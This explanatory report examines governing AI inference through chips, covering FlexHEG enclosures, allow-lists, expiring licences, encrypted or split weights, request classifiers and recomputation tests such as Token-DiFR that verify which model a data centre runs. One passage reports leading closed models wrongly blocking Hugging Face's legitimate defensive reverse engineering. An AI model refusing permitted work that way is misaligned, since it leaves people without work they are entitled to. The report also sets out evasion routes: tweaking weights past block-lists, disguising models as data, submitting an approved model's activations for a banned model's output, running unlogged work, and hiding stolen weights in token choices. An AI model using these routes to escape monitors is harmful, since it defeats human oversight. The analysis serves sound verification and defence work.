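# Restricting AI inference through chip governance, and the problem of covering every chip

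## Why anyone would restrict AI models through their chips

Chip governance means controlling artificial intelligence through the processors it runs on. In its most ambitious form, an authority would control nearly all of the world's AI chips, and could stop them from running a particular model or monitor them while they ran it. Researchers have worked on the idea mainly as a way for rival states, above all the United States and China, to check that each is keeping an agreement about dangerous AI. Some capable chips would probably stay outside the authority's reach, so how useful the arrangement is depends on what their owners could do with them.

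### Models, weights and chips

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer works through huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the model's outputs. During inference, a computer combines a user's question or task with the finished weights to produce an answer.

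Training and inference both come down to multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An AI chip is a processor built or mainly used for this work in data centres, with many arithmetic units running at once and fast memory close by to hold the weights. The commonest sort is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification points out, so nobody can tell what a chip is doing just from its model number. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and its staff have written much of the literature on this subject.)

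Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of only a few can then run it (inference), according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

A model's weights are data. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A copy works as well as the original, and anyone who has one can run the model wherever there is enough hardware.

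Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can refuse a request or ban a user. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home". The user can strip out the model's safeguards, and the developer has no way to know.

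### When limits on training are not enough

Most proposals for international control start with training, because training a leading model takes a lot of hardware in one place. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs) but let people keep using existing models. Barnett builds on the same plan and leaves inference unrestricted because he does not regard today's models as catastrophically dangerous. He applies that phrase to a model that could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to develop such a model, or be modified to do either.

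Once a model like that exists, a ban on training comes too late. If the developer says it has deleted the weights, other governments have no good way to check. Barnett notes that ordinary training already spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many checkpoints, or snapshots of the model at different stages. A developer could even extract the weights from secure hardware by measuring physical side effects of the computation. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even if the developer were telling the truth, its rivals would still want to monitor what its chips were running.

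The weights may also already be public or stolen. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times story from December 2026, places the two companies at or just below the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can fend off ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by capable states. The story relies on two unnamed sources, though Anthropic conceded that it needs to invest more against such threats. A thief would get much of the model's ability without paying for its development and without the company's safety limits.

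A government might also run the model in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mainly consider this case, since they assume that the party trying to cheat is a well-resourced state. They point out that outsiders could often detect widespread commercial or military use of a powerful model, but might not detect its use for cyber operations or for developing further AI. Barnett worries most about its use for AI development. A model able to automate AI research could produce rapid progress through inference alone, and inspectors looking for a giant training run would miss it.

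Barnett thinks controlling inference may prove prohibitively difficult, and that never training the dangerous model would cost far less. He does not conclude that governments should rely on inference controls. Avoiding training seems like the right advice beforehand, but it does not help a government facing a model already in circulation.

There is also a case against any restriction on inference. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers'. In one case reported by CBS News, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering as an attack and blocked them, so the company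 used open-weight models instead. This is a good reason to classify few models as too dangerous to run, but it does not settle what to do about a model that is too dangerous on any reasonable view.

### Why chips

If a government cannot recall copies of a model's weights, it can try to control the chips that run them, which are expensive physical objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chips with nuclear material: both have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, can be counted by inspectors, and come from a concentrated supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An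 authority with inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle track every new chip from the factory.

Part of this reasoning applies only to training. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development takes thousands of them. Running a model also uses expensive chips, but it doesn't take thousands. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored (one H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and does not measure memory). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, so restrictions on inference would have to cover much smaller clusters than restrictions on training.

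### Two conditions for checking how anyone uses a model

Scher and Thiergart set out what a verifier, meaning the state or body that checks whether others keep to a rule, would need in order to confirm anything about a model's use. The rule might be that nobody designs weapons with it, or that a safety filter always runs alongside it. In either case two things must hold:

- The verifier knows of every running copy of the model.
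- The intended oversight applies to each of those copies.

A verifier needs to know about every copy of a model and needs a filter on each one that the operators can't switch off. Even a perfect filter on a thousand known copies gives the verifier no information about any others. When nobody is allowed to run the model at all, the oversight consists only of refusal, so nearly all of the difficulty lies in knowing about every copy.

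They describe several ways to know where the copies are. They find it most promising to keep the weights inside a small number of guarded data centres, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking them out. Another way is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. A more speculative option is to split the model so that a small piece of the computation, perhaps one layer, could run only in a monitored centre, and the rest would be useless without it.

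All of these measures depend on nobody outside having a complete, readable copy of the weights. Once someone has published or stolen them, guards, encryption and missing layers no longer help. The remaining option on Scher and Thiergart's list is to put the vast majority of the world's AI chips under a regime that either prevents them from running the model or monitors them when they do. The chips might have tamper-resistant security processors (one design is called FlexHEG) and run only models on an approved list.

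Scher and Thiergart's verdict is that this approach "could build confidence but is unlikely to provide strong guarantees". The reason they give is the difficulty of making sure that the regime covers all AI chips. Elsewhere in the report they add some detail:

- Somebody must decide which chips the restrictions apply to, and they call this a key uncertainty.
- The restrictions must be secure enough to hold against the chips' owners.
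- If the model needs a lot of hardware, say more than 64 cutting-edge AI chips, control may be feasible but would be very difficult.
- If the model runs on consumer hardware, bringing all such hardware under an authority is probably infeasible.

They soften that last point by adding that a consumer machine might run the model so much more slowly than a data-centre chip that restricting data-centre chips alone would still do some good. In 2024 they estimated that widely applied chip restrictions would take two to six years to become feasible. The two researchers based these judgements on a literature review and conversations with experts, not on a calculation or an experiment. Still, both work for an institute that wants strict international limits on AI, so they had little motive to understate what chip controls could do.

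### The three tasks of a regime

Any regime that restricts AI models through their chips must cover existing chips, cover new ones, and control what covered chips do. Scher and colleagues organise their draft treaty around these three tasks, and Koopmanschap and Barten use them to test other proposals, with a criterion of success for each task.

To monitor existing chips, the authority has to find every collection large enough to break the rule. States would declare most of them when they joined, and the authority would search for any they left out. It also has to track each new chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a monitored building. Finally, it has to prevent every monitored facility from breaking the rule, using inspectors, cameras, devices on the chips or some combination of these.

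Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips and controlling monitored ones manageable, because each has a crude last resort. The authority can halt chip production if it cannot track it, and can cut the power to a monitored data centre if it cannot trust what is happening there. Either would be a drastic way to enforce a rule against one model, since legitimate work would stop too. The authority has no similar last resort for chips it hasn't found. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings to search, so they expect detection of hidden chips to fail first as the hardware needed for a violation shrinks. If the tracking of new chips works, however, the authority only has to search for hidden ones at the start. Their analysis leaves out consumer GPUs, so it is optimistic about restricting any model small enough to run at home.

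### Confidence and guarantees

Suppose a school wants nobody to use a phone during an exam, and teachers collect 98 phones at the door from a class of 100. Everyone can now be more confident, by a little or a lot, that there will be less cheating. But the head teacher cannot promise that no pupil looked up an answer, because one phone is enough, and the two pupils who kept theirs are the most likely to use them. If cheating took thirty phones working together, the head teacher could make that promise, because only two phones were left.

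A strong guarantee about AI inference is an assurance that no prohibited inference takes place, even when a well-resourced state is trying to evade the restrictions. Whether broad chip controls could ever support such a guarantee depends heavily on how much hardware the model needs. Suppose there are a million capable chips and the authority covers 99 per cent of them. The remaining 10,000 could run 156 copies of a model that needs 64 chips, but they could not run even one copy of a model that needs 20,000.

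Confidence may be worth having even without a guarantee. Scher and Thiergart define verification as whatever gives one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, and they argue that several imperfect mechanisms could together make an effective regime. A regime that leaves room for ten hidden copies of a model still helps a government that fears a thousand, though it helps much less if a single copy would be enough for catastrophe.

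### No such authority exists yet

As of December 2026, no government or other body has the power to decide which models the world's AI chips may run. The closest thing is probably a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule can require an overseas data centre to have a licence to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule restricts who may use the chips, but not which models they run.

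The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, would go a little further. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not passed it as of early December. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a March 2026 version that gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill's supporters stress its limits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites wording that says the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area. Restricting inference would require something much like a kill switch for particular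 models.

US-China diplomacy on AI has not yet reached chip governance. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for the treaty they proposed did not exist. The technology is also unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western experts, describes verification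 mechanisms that vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

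## Proposed designs for controlling what a chip may run

Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to make an AI chip run some models and refuse others. No finished system exists to test yet, so they argue from how chips, encryption and tamper-resistant packaging already work. The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed design, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British government research funding agency ARIA, expands it.

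### Inside a FlexHEG chip

The AI chip and all its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read part of the AI chip's internal state. The guarantee processor's software would contain the rules for what the AI chip may run, and an interlock would keep the AI chip from executing any instruction that the guarantee processor had not marked as permitted.

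The guarantee processor also holds a private key, a secret number unique to the device, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which device sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A signed statement about what a chip is or what it is running is called an attestation.

The enclosure protects all of this from the chip's owner, who has physical access and can attack it with drills, probes and lasers. One way to detect a break-in is to run a fine conducting track back and forth around the enclosure and continuously measure the track's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts through it. The system would then erase the keys, and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip is unplugged.

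Manufacturers have protected small encryption processors in this kind of enclosure for over 20 years, and IBM and Private Machines sell models certified at the highest grade of the US federal standard. GPUs are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a chip producing 700 watts behind two centimetres of copper would be 42 °C hotter than the copper's outer surface, so it would reach 62 °C in a 20 °C room, which a GPU can tolerate. Petrie and colleagues expect engineers to solve the heat problem, but they do not know whether a state could defeat the best enclosures or how much each break-in would cost.

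*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the processor and the enclosure as separate products, partly because different parties may need to make them. The processor should withstand an attacker who has got through the enclosure. It also needs a reliable clock to apply rules that involve dates.

Rules on a separate processor are easier to audit than rules built into the AI chip's own secret circuitry. However, someone could obtain unrestricted AI chips by intercepting them before a factory joins them to their guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that the AI chip won't work without its guarantee processor.

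### One request, step by step

Suppose an international authority has approved certain models, and a company wants to use one of them to answer a customer's question. If a designer combined the parts that Petrie and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe, the request would go roughly as follows:

1. The company loads the model's weights and the program that runs them. Both arrive through the guarantee processor, which decrypts them if necessary.
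2. The guarantee processor computes a fingerprint of the weights and the program, which cryptographers call a hash. It is a short string of digits that a fixed recipe produces from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that shares it. The processor looks for the hash on an allow-list, a signed list of approved models.
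3. The processor checks that the chip has a genuine licence that has not expired.
4. If both checks succeed, the interlock lets the chip work, and the customer gets an answer. If either fails, the company gets an error message.
5. The processor signs a record that this chip ran the model with this hash at this time. The company keeps the record and shows an inspector as much of it as the rules require. The inspector might also rerun a sample of the work on trusted hardware.

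The fingerprint only needs checking when the company loads the weights, so later questions to the same model would need little extra work. Constantly routing traffic through a second processor could slow the chip more. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, nobody has yet published how large the slowdown would be.

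Large models do not fit on one chip, so each guarantee processor has access to only part of the weights. The processors would have to fingerprint their parts separately and exchange signed messages confirming that the parts together make up an approved model. Petrie and colleagues consider this sort of scheme a significant but solvable software challenge. The nearest commercial equivalent is confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's H100 that keeps a customer's data secret from the data centre's owner. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, it did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of GPUs would support them.

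### Why a block-list is easy to evade

A block-list, which lets chips run everything except a few banned models, is easy to evade because changing a single digit in a file changes its hash completely. Someone with a banned model could add a millionth to one of its weights. The model would work as before, but its hash would no longer match the one on the block-list, so the chip would run it. With an allow-list, the chip would not run the altered model, because it runs only models whose hashes are on the list.

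To block every model that resembles the banned one, the authority would need a program that recognises the banned model after any combination of changes to its weights. People often make such changes for ordinary reasons, such as training a model a little further or rounding its numbers to save memory. The evader also owns the chip, and can keep changing the weights until the program fails to recognise the model.

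The allow-list has to include programs as well as weights. A chip processes weights as tables of numbers, like other data, so an owner could load a banned model as the data for a supposed climate simulation. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe a much tighter list, under which chips would run only code that an authority had approved. The authority could certify, for example, running the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on one type of Nvidia server, and would issue the exact code for it.

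They estimated in 2024 that this would take two to five years to develop. They gave two to 15 years for the reverse approach, in which chips run everything except certain forbidden operations, and added that it may be impossible. Their example of a forbidden operation was backpropagation, the training step that works out how to adjust each weight, which is mathematically similar to permitted operations. A banned model's inference is even harder to pick out because it consists of the same operations as any other model's.

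An allow-list would heavily burden harmless users. A hospital that adapted an approved model to its own records would need approval to use the new weights, and a physicist would need approval to run a new simulation. The authority could exempt small jobs, but dangerous models may be small too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Puri's finding that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks from miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

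### Licences that run out

Offline licensing is a simpler proposal that doesn't use fingerprints. A chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator, like software that stops when a subscription ends. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it.

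Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a chip ticking 1.7 billion times a second about a week. The regulator signs the file. When the chip starts up, the firmware checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then stores the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work. The meter counts down, and when it reaches zero the chip halts until it gets another licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can bring the file on a drive.

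This works only if the owner cannot load different firmware, go back to an older version that lacks the licence check, or erase the record of used licences. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already has the necessary protections. He is less sure that it has enough room for the records, because the secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which would limit how many licences a chip could use in its lifetime.

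A skilled owner might still tamper with the meter, or with the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie replies that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a good reply for huge training runs but a much weaker one for inference, where an attacker who alters 16 or 64 chips may have enough hardware to run the model. Scher and Thiergart think that firmware licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state, and suggest adding security cameras or other ways to detect tampering.

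The taxonomy also describes a sturdier version, which Petrie designed separately. The chip would have thousands of licence checks instead of one, and each would control a small piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand checks at 40,000 transistors each would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once each check has its own defences against voltage tampering and against attackers who read secrets from its power use.

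However secure it is, a licence of this kind only turns a chip on or off, so it cannot block one model while letting another run. To restrict a particular model, a regulator would have to find out by other means who was running it and stop renewing their licences. In an emergency, the regulator could delay all renewals, but this would also halt all legitimate work on covered chips as their allowances ran out.

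### Controls on the weights

Other designs restrict where a model's weights can go or how people can use them. A developer who encrypts the weights for chosen chips can also require those chips to keep agreed safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one state could then give another permanent, private use of its model. The second state would run the model on its own chips but could not copy it, modify it or remove the safeguards.

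Encryption requires stronger chip security than licensing does. Defeating the licence check on one chip gives an attacker the use of only that chip, but an attacker who extracts decrypted weights from it can run the model on any suitable hardware and pass copies to others. In their list of requirements, Petrie and colleagues say that making extraction expensive on each device would be enough against some threats, but that preventing even one extraction would be better against others. Scher and Thiergart doubt that chips could withstand physical attacks on their keys without substantial hardening.

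Splitting the model, so that one essential layer runs only in a monitored centre, avoids this reliance on the operator's chips. Those chips could even be in a secret building. Scher and Thiergart estimated one to five years for this and identified several weak points:

- The centre has to keep its layer secret, even from the country that hosts it.
- An operator could record what goes into the centre and what comes back, and train a replacement for the missing layer.
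- The centre sees intermediate numbers instead of readable text, so it cannot easily tell what anyone is using the model for. The operator could send the text as well, and the centre could rerun a small fraction of the requests to check that the text is genuine.

A third approach allows the model but filters what people do with it. A smaller model, called a classifier, would mark each request and answer as permitted or not. Scher and Thiergart imagine one country writing the classifier and another having to run it, with only the verdict going back. The country running it should not be able to see how it works, since that would make it easier to fool. A multinational committee with no outside connections could examine anything the classifier flags. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the classifier would take one to two years to develop and cost less than 10 per cent as much to run as the model's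 own inference.

The classifier does not have to be very good, because a serious violation would probably take many requests and catching one would be enough to expose it. A classifier that misses 99 out of 100 prohibited requests would still have a better than 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 500, if its misses are independent. They might not be if the violator finds a wording that always gets through. The rule must also be one a classifier can apply. "Nothing about cybersecurity" is much easier to enforce than "nothing for offensive cyber operations", though it would also block people trying to defend their networks.

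Filtering depends on every request reaching the classifier. One solution is to have secure hardware attest that the classifier has checked a batch of requests, and to make the AI chips process only batches with that attestation. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to four years to develop a way to verify that classifiers are running, and thought that chips would probably need better security first.

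### Keeping the weights in a few guarded places

Scher and Thiergart prefer to confine the weights to a few data centres. Inspectors would then have to watch only a handful of buildings instead of millions of chips, and the chips would not have to be redesigned first. Developers already have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but protecting them from their own governments would take much better security than they need for business. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to five years, and called putting FlexHEGs on all AI chips "likely much more difficult to achieve".

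I compare the designs below by what an attacker gains from one successful break, and by how useful each design is when anyone can download a model's weights.

| Design | What has to be secure | What one break gives an attacker | Use once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Every covered chip | One unrestricted chip | Stops the model on covered chips |
| Expiring licences | Every covered chip | One chip that keeps working | Can switch off chips, but not one model |
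| Encrypted weights | Every chip with a key | A readable copy of the weights | None |
| Split model | The monitored centre | The missing piece | None |
| Classifier | The chips, and their link to the classifier | Unfiltered use of the model | Only where chips won't run the model without it |
| Confined weights | A few guarded sites | A readable copy of the weights | None |

Confining a model is a better choice than restricting chips if its weights have not leaked. Once anyone can download the weights, guarding a few copies achieves nothing, and restricting chips is the only option left.

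### How soon any of this could be ready

Scher and Thiergart's figures from November 2024 are for designing and implementing each measure:

- one to three years for operating licences on current chips through firmware;
- two to five years for FlexHEGs, whether inspectors retrofit them to existing chips or manufacturers supply them with new ones;
- two to six years for restrictions covering nearly all AI chips.

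They thought that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then begin retrofitting. But for all of these figures, they assumed political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They called their assumptions "very optimistic" and had low confidence in most of the estimates. The last range is therefore a guess at how long a crash programme would take once somebody began one, not a prediction that broad restrictions will arrive between late 2026 and late 2030.

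A more recent assessment, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), sorts mechanisms into four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. It places FlexHEG, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences in the research and development grade, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It rates schemes that need several governments to approve a training run as speculative. Ansari based the grades on published literature, without doing any tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

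In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements, which are the hard part. In their 2025 study, they still warned that early versions might have to compromise on security.

Even a finished design would take years to reach most of the world's chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. The taxonomy adds four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, compared with Scher and Thiergart's two to six for broad restrictions. Retrofitting could explain some of the difference, because it would cover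 older chips without waiting for owners to replace them. But it would require physical access, so it could only reach chips that the authority had already found.

These controls would mostly not cover consumer hardware. CNAS recommends building them primarily into data-centre chips, and perhaps adding limited ones to consumer GPUs if governments start to restrict exports of those GPUs. Petrie and colleagues list as a limitation that FlexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI. Most work on hardware controls has also focused on training, and the taxonomy finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing inference.

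### Objections to built-in controls

Attackers could gain control of a mechanism for shutting down chips. A thief with the regulator's private key could issue licences to anyone, and a thief with the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that ignores licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key would not be enough. The FlexHEG design separates the self-destruct system from the guarantee processor so that nobody can remotely destroy chips in bulk. Petrie and colleagues would also publish the whole FlexHEG design for outsiders to audit.

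These precautions would limit the damage from a flaw but would not rule one out. The taxonomy recounts a long series of successful attacks on SGX, Intel's secure area for protecting data on ordinary processors. The design of the AI chip inside the enclosure would probably remain a trade secret even if the guarantee processor's design were public. CNAS accepts that existing security features need hardening before anyone relies on them against a determined adversary, and proposes public prizes for finding security flaws in today's chips.

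Privacy is a concern because the guarantee processor can read everything that passes through it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy specialists, warns that careless designs could help governments spy on citizens and could expose companies' trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues reply that a chip which enforces rules by itself has little need to report anything. Their design would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review, and could work without a network connection. If an inspector needs a report, the processor could simplify it, for example by confirming that a model's training stayed below some limit without giving the amount.

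I find this reply fairly convincing for an allow-list, which only has to identify the model. It is less convincing for classifiers, which have to read users' prompts and the model's answers, and may pass some of them to a committee. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

Lennart Heim, who has written widely on governing AI through computing power, gives several reasons for caution about these mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart cite him on how long new chips take to make up a significant share of the world's computing power. The taxonomy reports that he and his colleagues judged it impossible, with the secure hardware then available, to verify a workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data. It also quotes a warning by Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive controls "risk infringing on civil liberties", and that central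 control of computing could entrench existing inequalities of power. Better engineering may eventually solve the verification problem, and retrofitting may shorten the wait for new chips, but neither would settle who should control the mechanisms.

Deciding who controls the licences is especially difficult between states. If one government or company controlled them, it could shut down another country's AI industry by refusing to renew them. Established firms might also lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and an authoritarian government could use the list of approved models to censor. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that chips accept new rules only if a set number of authorised parties have signed them, so that no single party could impose a rule.

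Requiring many signatures can let a minority of signers shut chips down. If five of seven states must sign each update, and chips stop working after three months without one, any three states could halt every covered chip in the world by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues propose letting owners return at any time to a permanent set of basic rules, such as a maximum number of chips working together.

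This escape route could defeat a ban on running a particular model. If the basic rules only limited clusters to 64 chips, an owner could switch to them and run any banned model that fits on 64 chips. The authority could prevent this by making the allow-list part of the permanent rules, but then owners couldn't escape the allow-list if someone abused it.

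## Experiments on checking what a chip is running

Nobody has built a chip that enforces an allow-list, but researchers have built and tested several ways to find out what an ordinary chip is running. A verifier could use them to catch forbidden work instead of blocking it. The best-developed method reruns some of a data centre's work and compares the results. Others use the electricity a chip draws, or the data that enters and leaves the building.

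### Running the work again

Suppose a data centre has promised to run only one approved model. It logs every request, every answer and the settings that produced the answer, and regularly sends the verifier a hash of the log. The verifier can't read the log from the hash, but can use the hash to detect any later change to the log. Later, in a step called recomputation, the verifier picks some entries at random and runs the same requests through a trusted copy of the approved model. If a different model produced the logged answers, they won't match the copy's answers.

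Even honest answers don't match exactly, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 down to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds up to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

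Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove most of this variation, but only if both sides use the same type of chip and the same program. Otherwise the verifier needs a test that tolerates some disagreement.

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every candidate token a score. Common inference software then adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence, so a verifier who knows the seed can predict nearly every token. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98 per cent of tokens matched the prediction.

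Their test, Token-DiFR, measures how bad each mismatch is. If candidate *i* has score *s* and random number *g*, its total is

*z(i)* = *s(i)* + *T* × *g(i)*

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Token-DiFR takes the verifier's highest total and subtracts the total for the token that the data centre actually returned. Suppose "sofa" totals 8.31, "couch" 8.30 and "banana" 2.10. If the data centre returned "couch", the difference is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If it returned "banana", the difference is 6.21, and rounding is not a plausible excuse. The test caps very large differences and averages the results over many tokens.

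The verifier can feed the whole logged answer into the model in one pass and get the scores for every position. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again, and it prevents one early mismatch from changing everything after it.

### What recomputation can detect

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They used 2,000 prompts and collected about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups ran the model as specified, but on different chips or software. Others made changes a customer would want to know about, such as rounding the weights to four bits each to save memory.

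Token-DiFR detected the four-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. With false alarms held to 1 per cent, it scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was harder to check. Its answers varied so much between honest set-ups that the standard test could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One honest program differed from the others about as much as one of the deliberate changes did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main results for that model. The test worked well again when the verifier used the same chips and software as the data centre. An inspection agency would therefore do better to copy each data centre's equipment than to apply one tolerance everywhere.

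None of these changes replaced the model with a different one. A replacement should be easier to catch, since a different model would usually differ from the original on far more tokens than a rounded version would.

Some tests compare a model's internal values instead of the text it produces. TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, records the 128 largest values from the model's final hidden layer. Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses all the values at a chosen point in the model, and can detect four-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, it needed 7.25 bytes of extra data per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32.

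These internal tests have a serious weakness for enforcing a ban, because they show that the approved model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. An operator could get an answer from a banned model, run the approved model over it afterwards, and submit the approved model's internal numbers. Token-DiFR should catch this, because the banned model's words would not match what the approved model would generate with the same seed.

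Cryptographers can also prove mathematically that a computation was correct, without anyone repeating it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates of 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

Recomputation takes much less computing power, but a trusted machine needs the model's weights and the exact procedure for choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test speculative decoding, a common method of speeding up answers by having a small model draft tokens for a large one to check.

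The larger problem is that rerunning declared work can't detect undeclared work. An operator could answer every logged request honestly and run a banned model in the time left over, and the reruns would still match the log. To rule this out, the verifier also needs evidence that the chips did nothing else, or that no unlogged requests or answers entered or left the building.

### When someone is trying to cheat

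Most of the changes tested in the *DiFR* experiments are ones a careless or stingy company might make, not ones a determined cheat would use. The main exception was a simple trick in which Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded model until it fooled an older test that ignores the seed. That test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a hacker who controls a company's inference server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights. The hacker can hide data in ordinary answers, for example by choosing "sofa" to send a 0 and "couch" to send a 1. The company logs all the answers and reruns a random sample on a separate, trusted server.

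Using four models and 500 prompts, the paper calculated the most information that any hacker could hide in tokens the test would accept, rather than staging particular attacks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5 per cent of the information sent. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, since the paper gives it as below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions.

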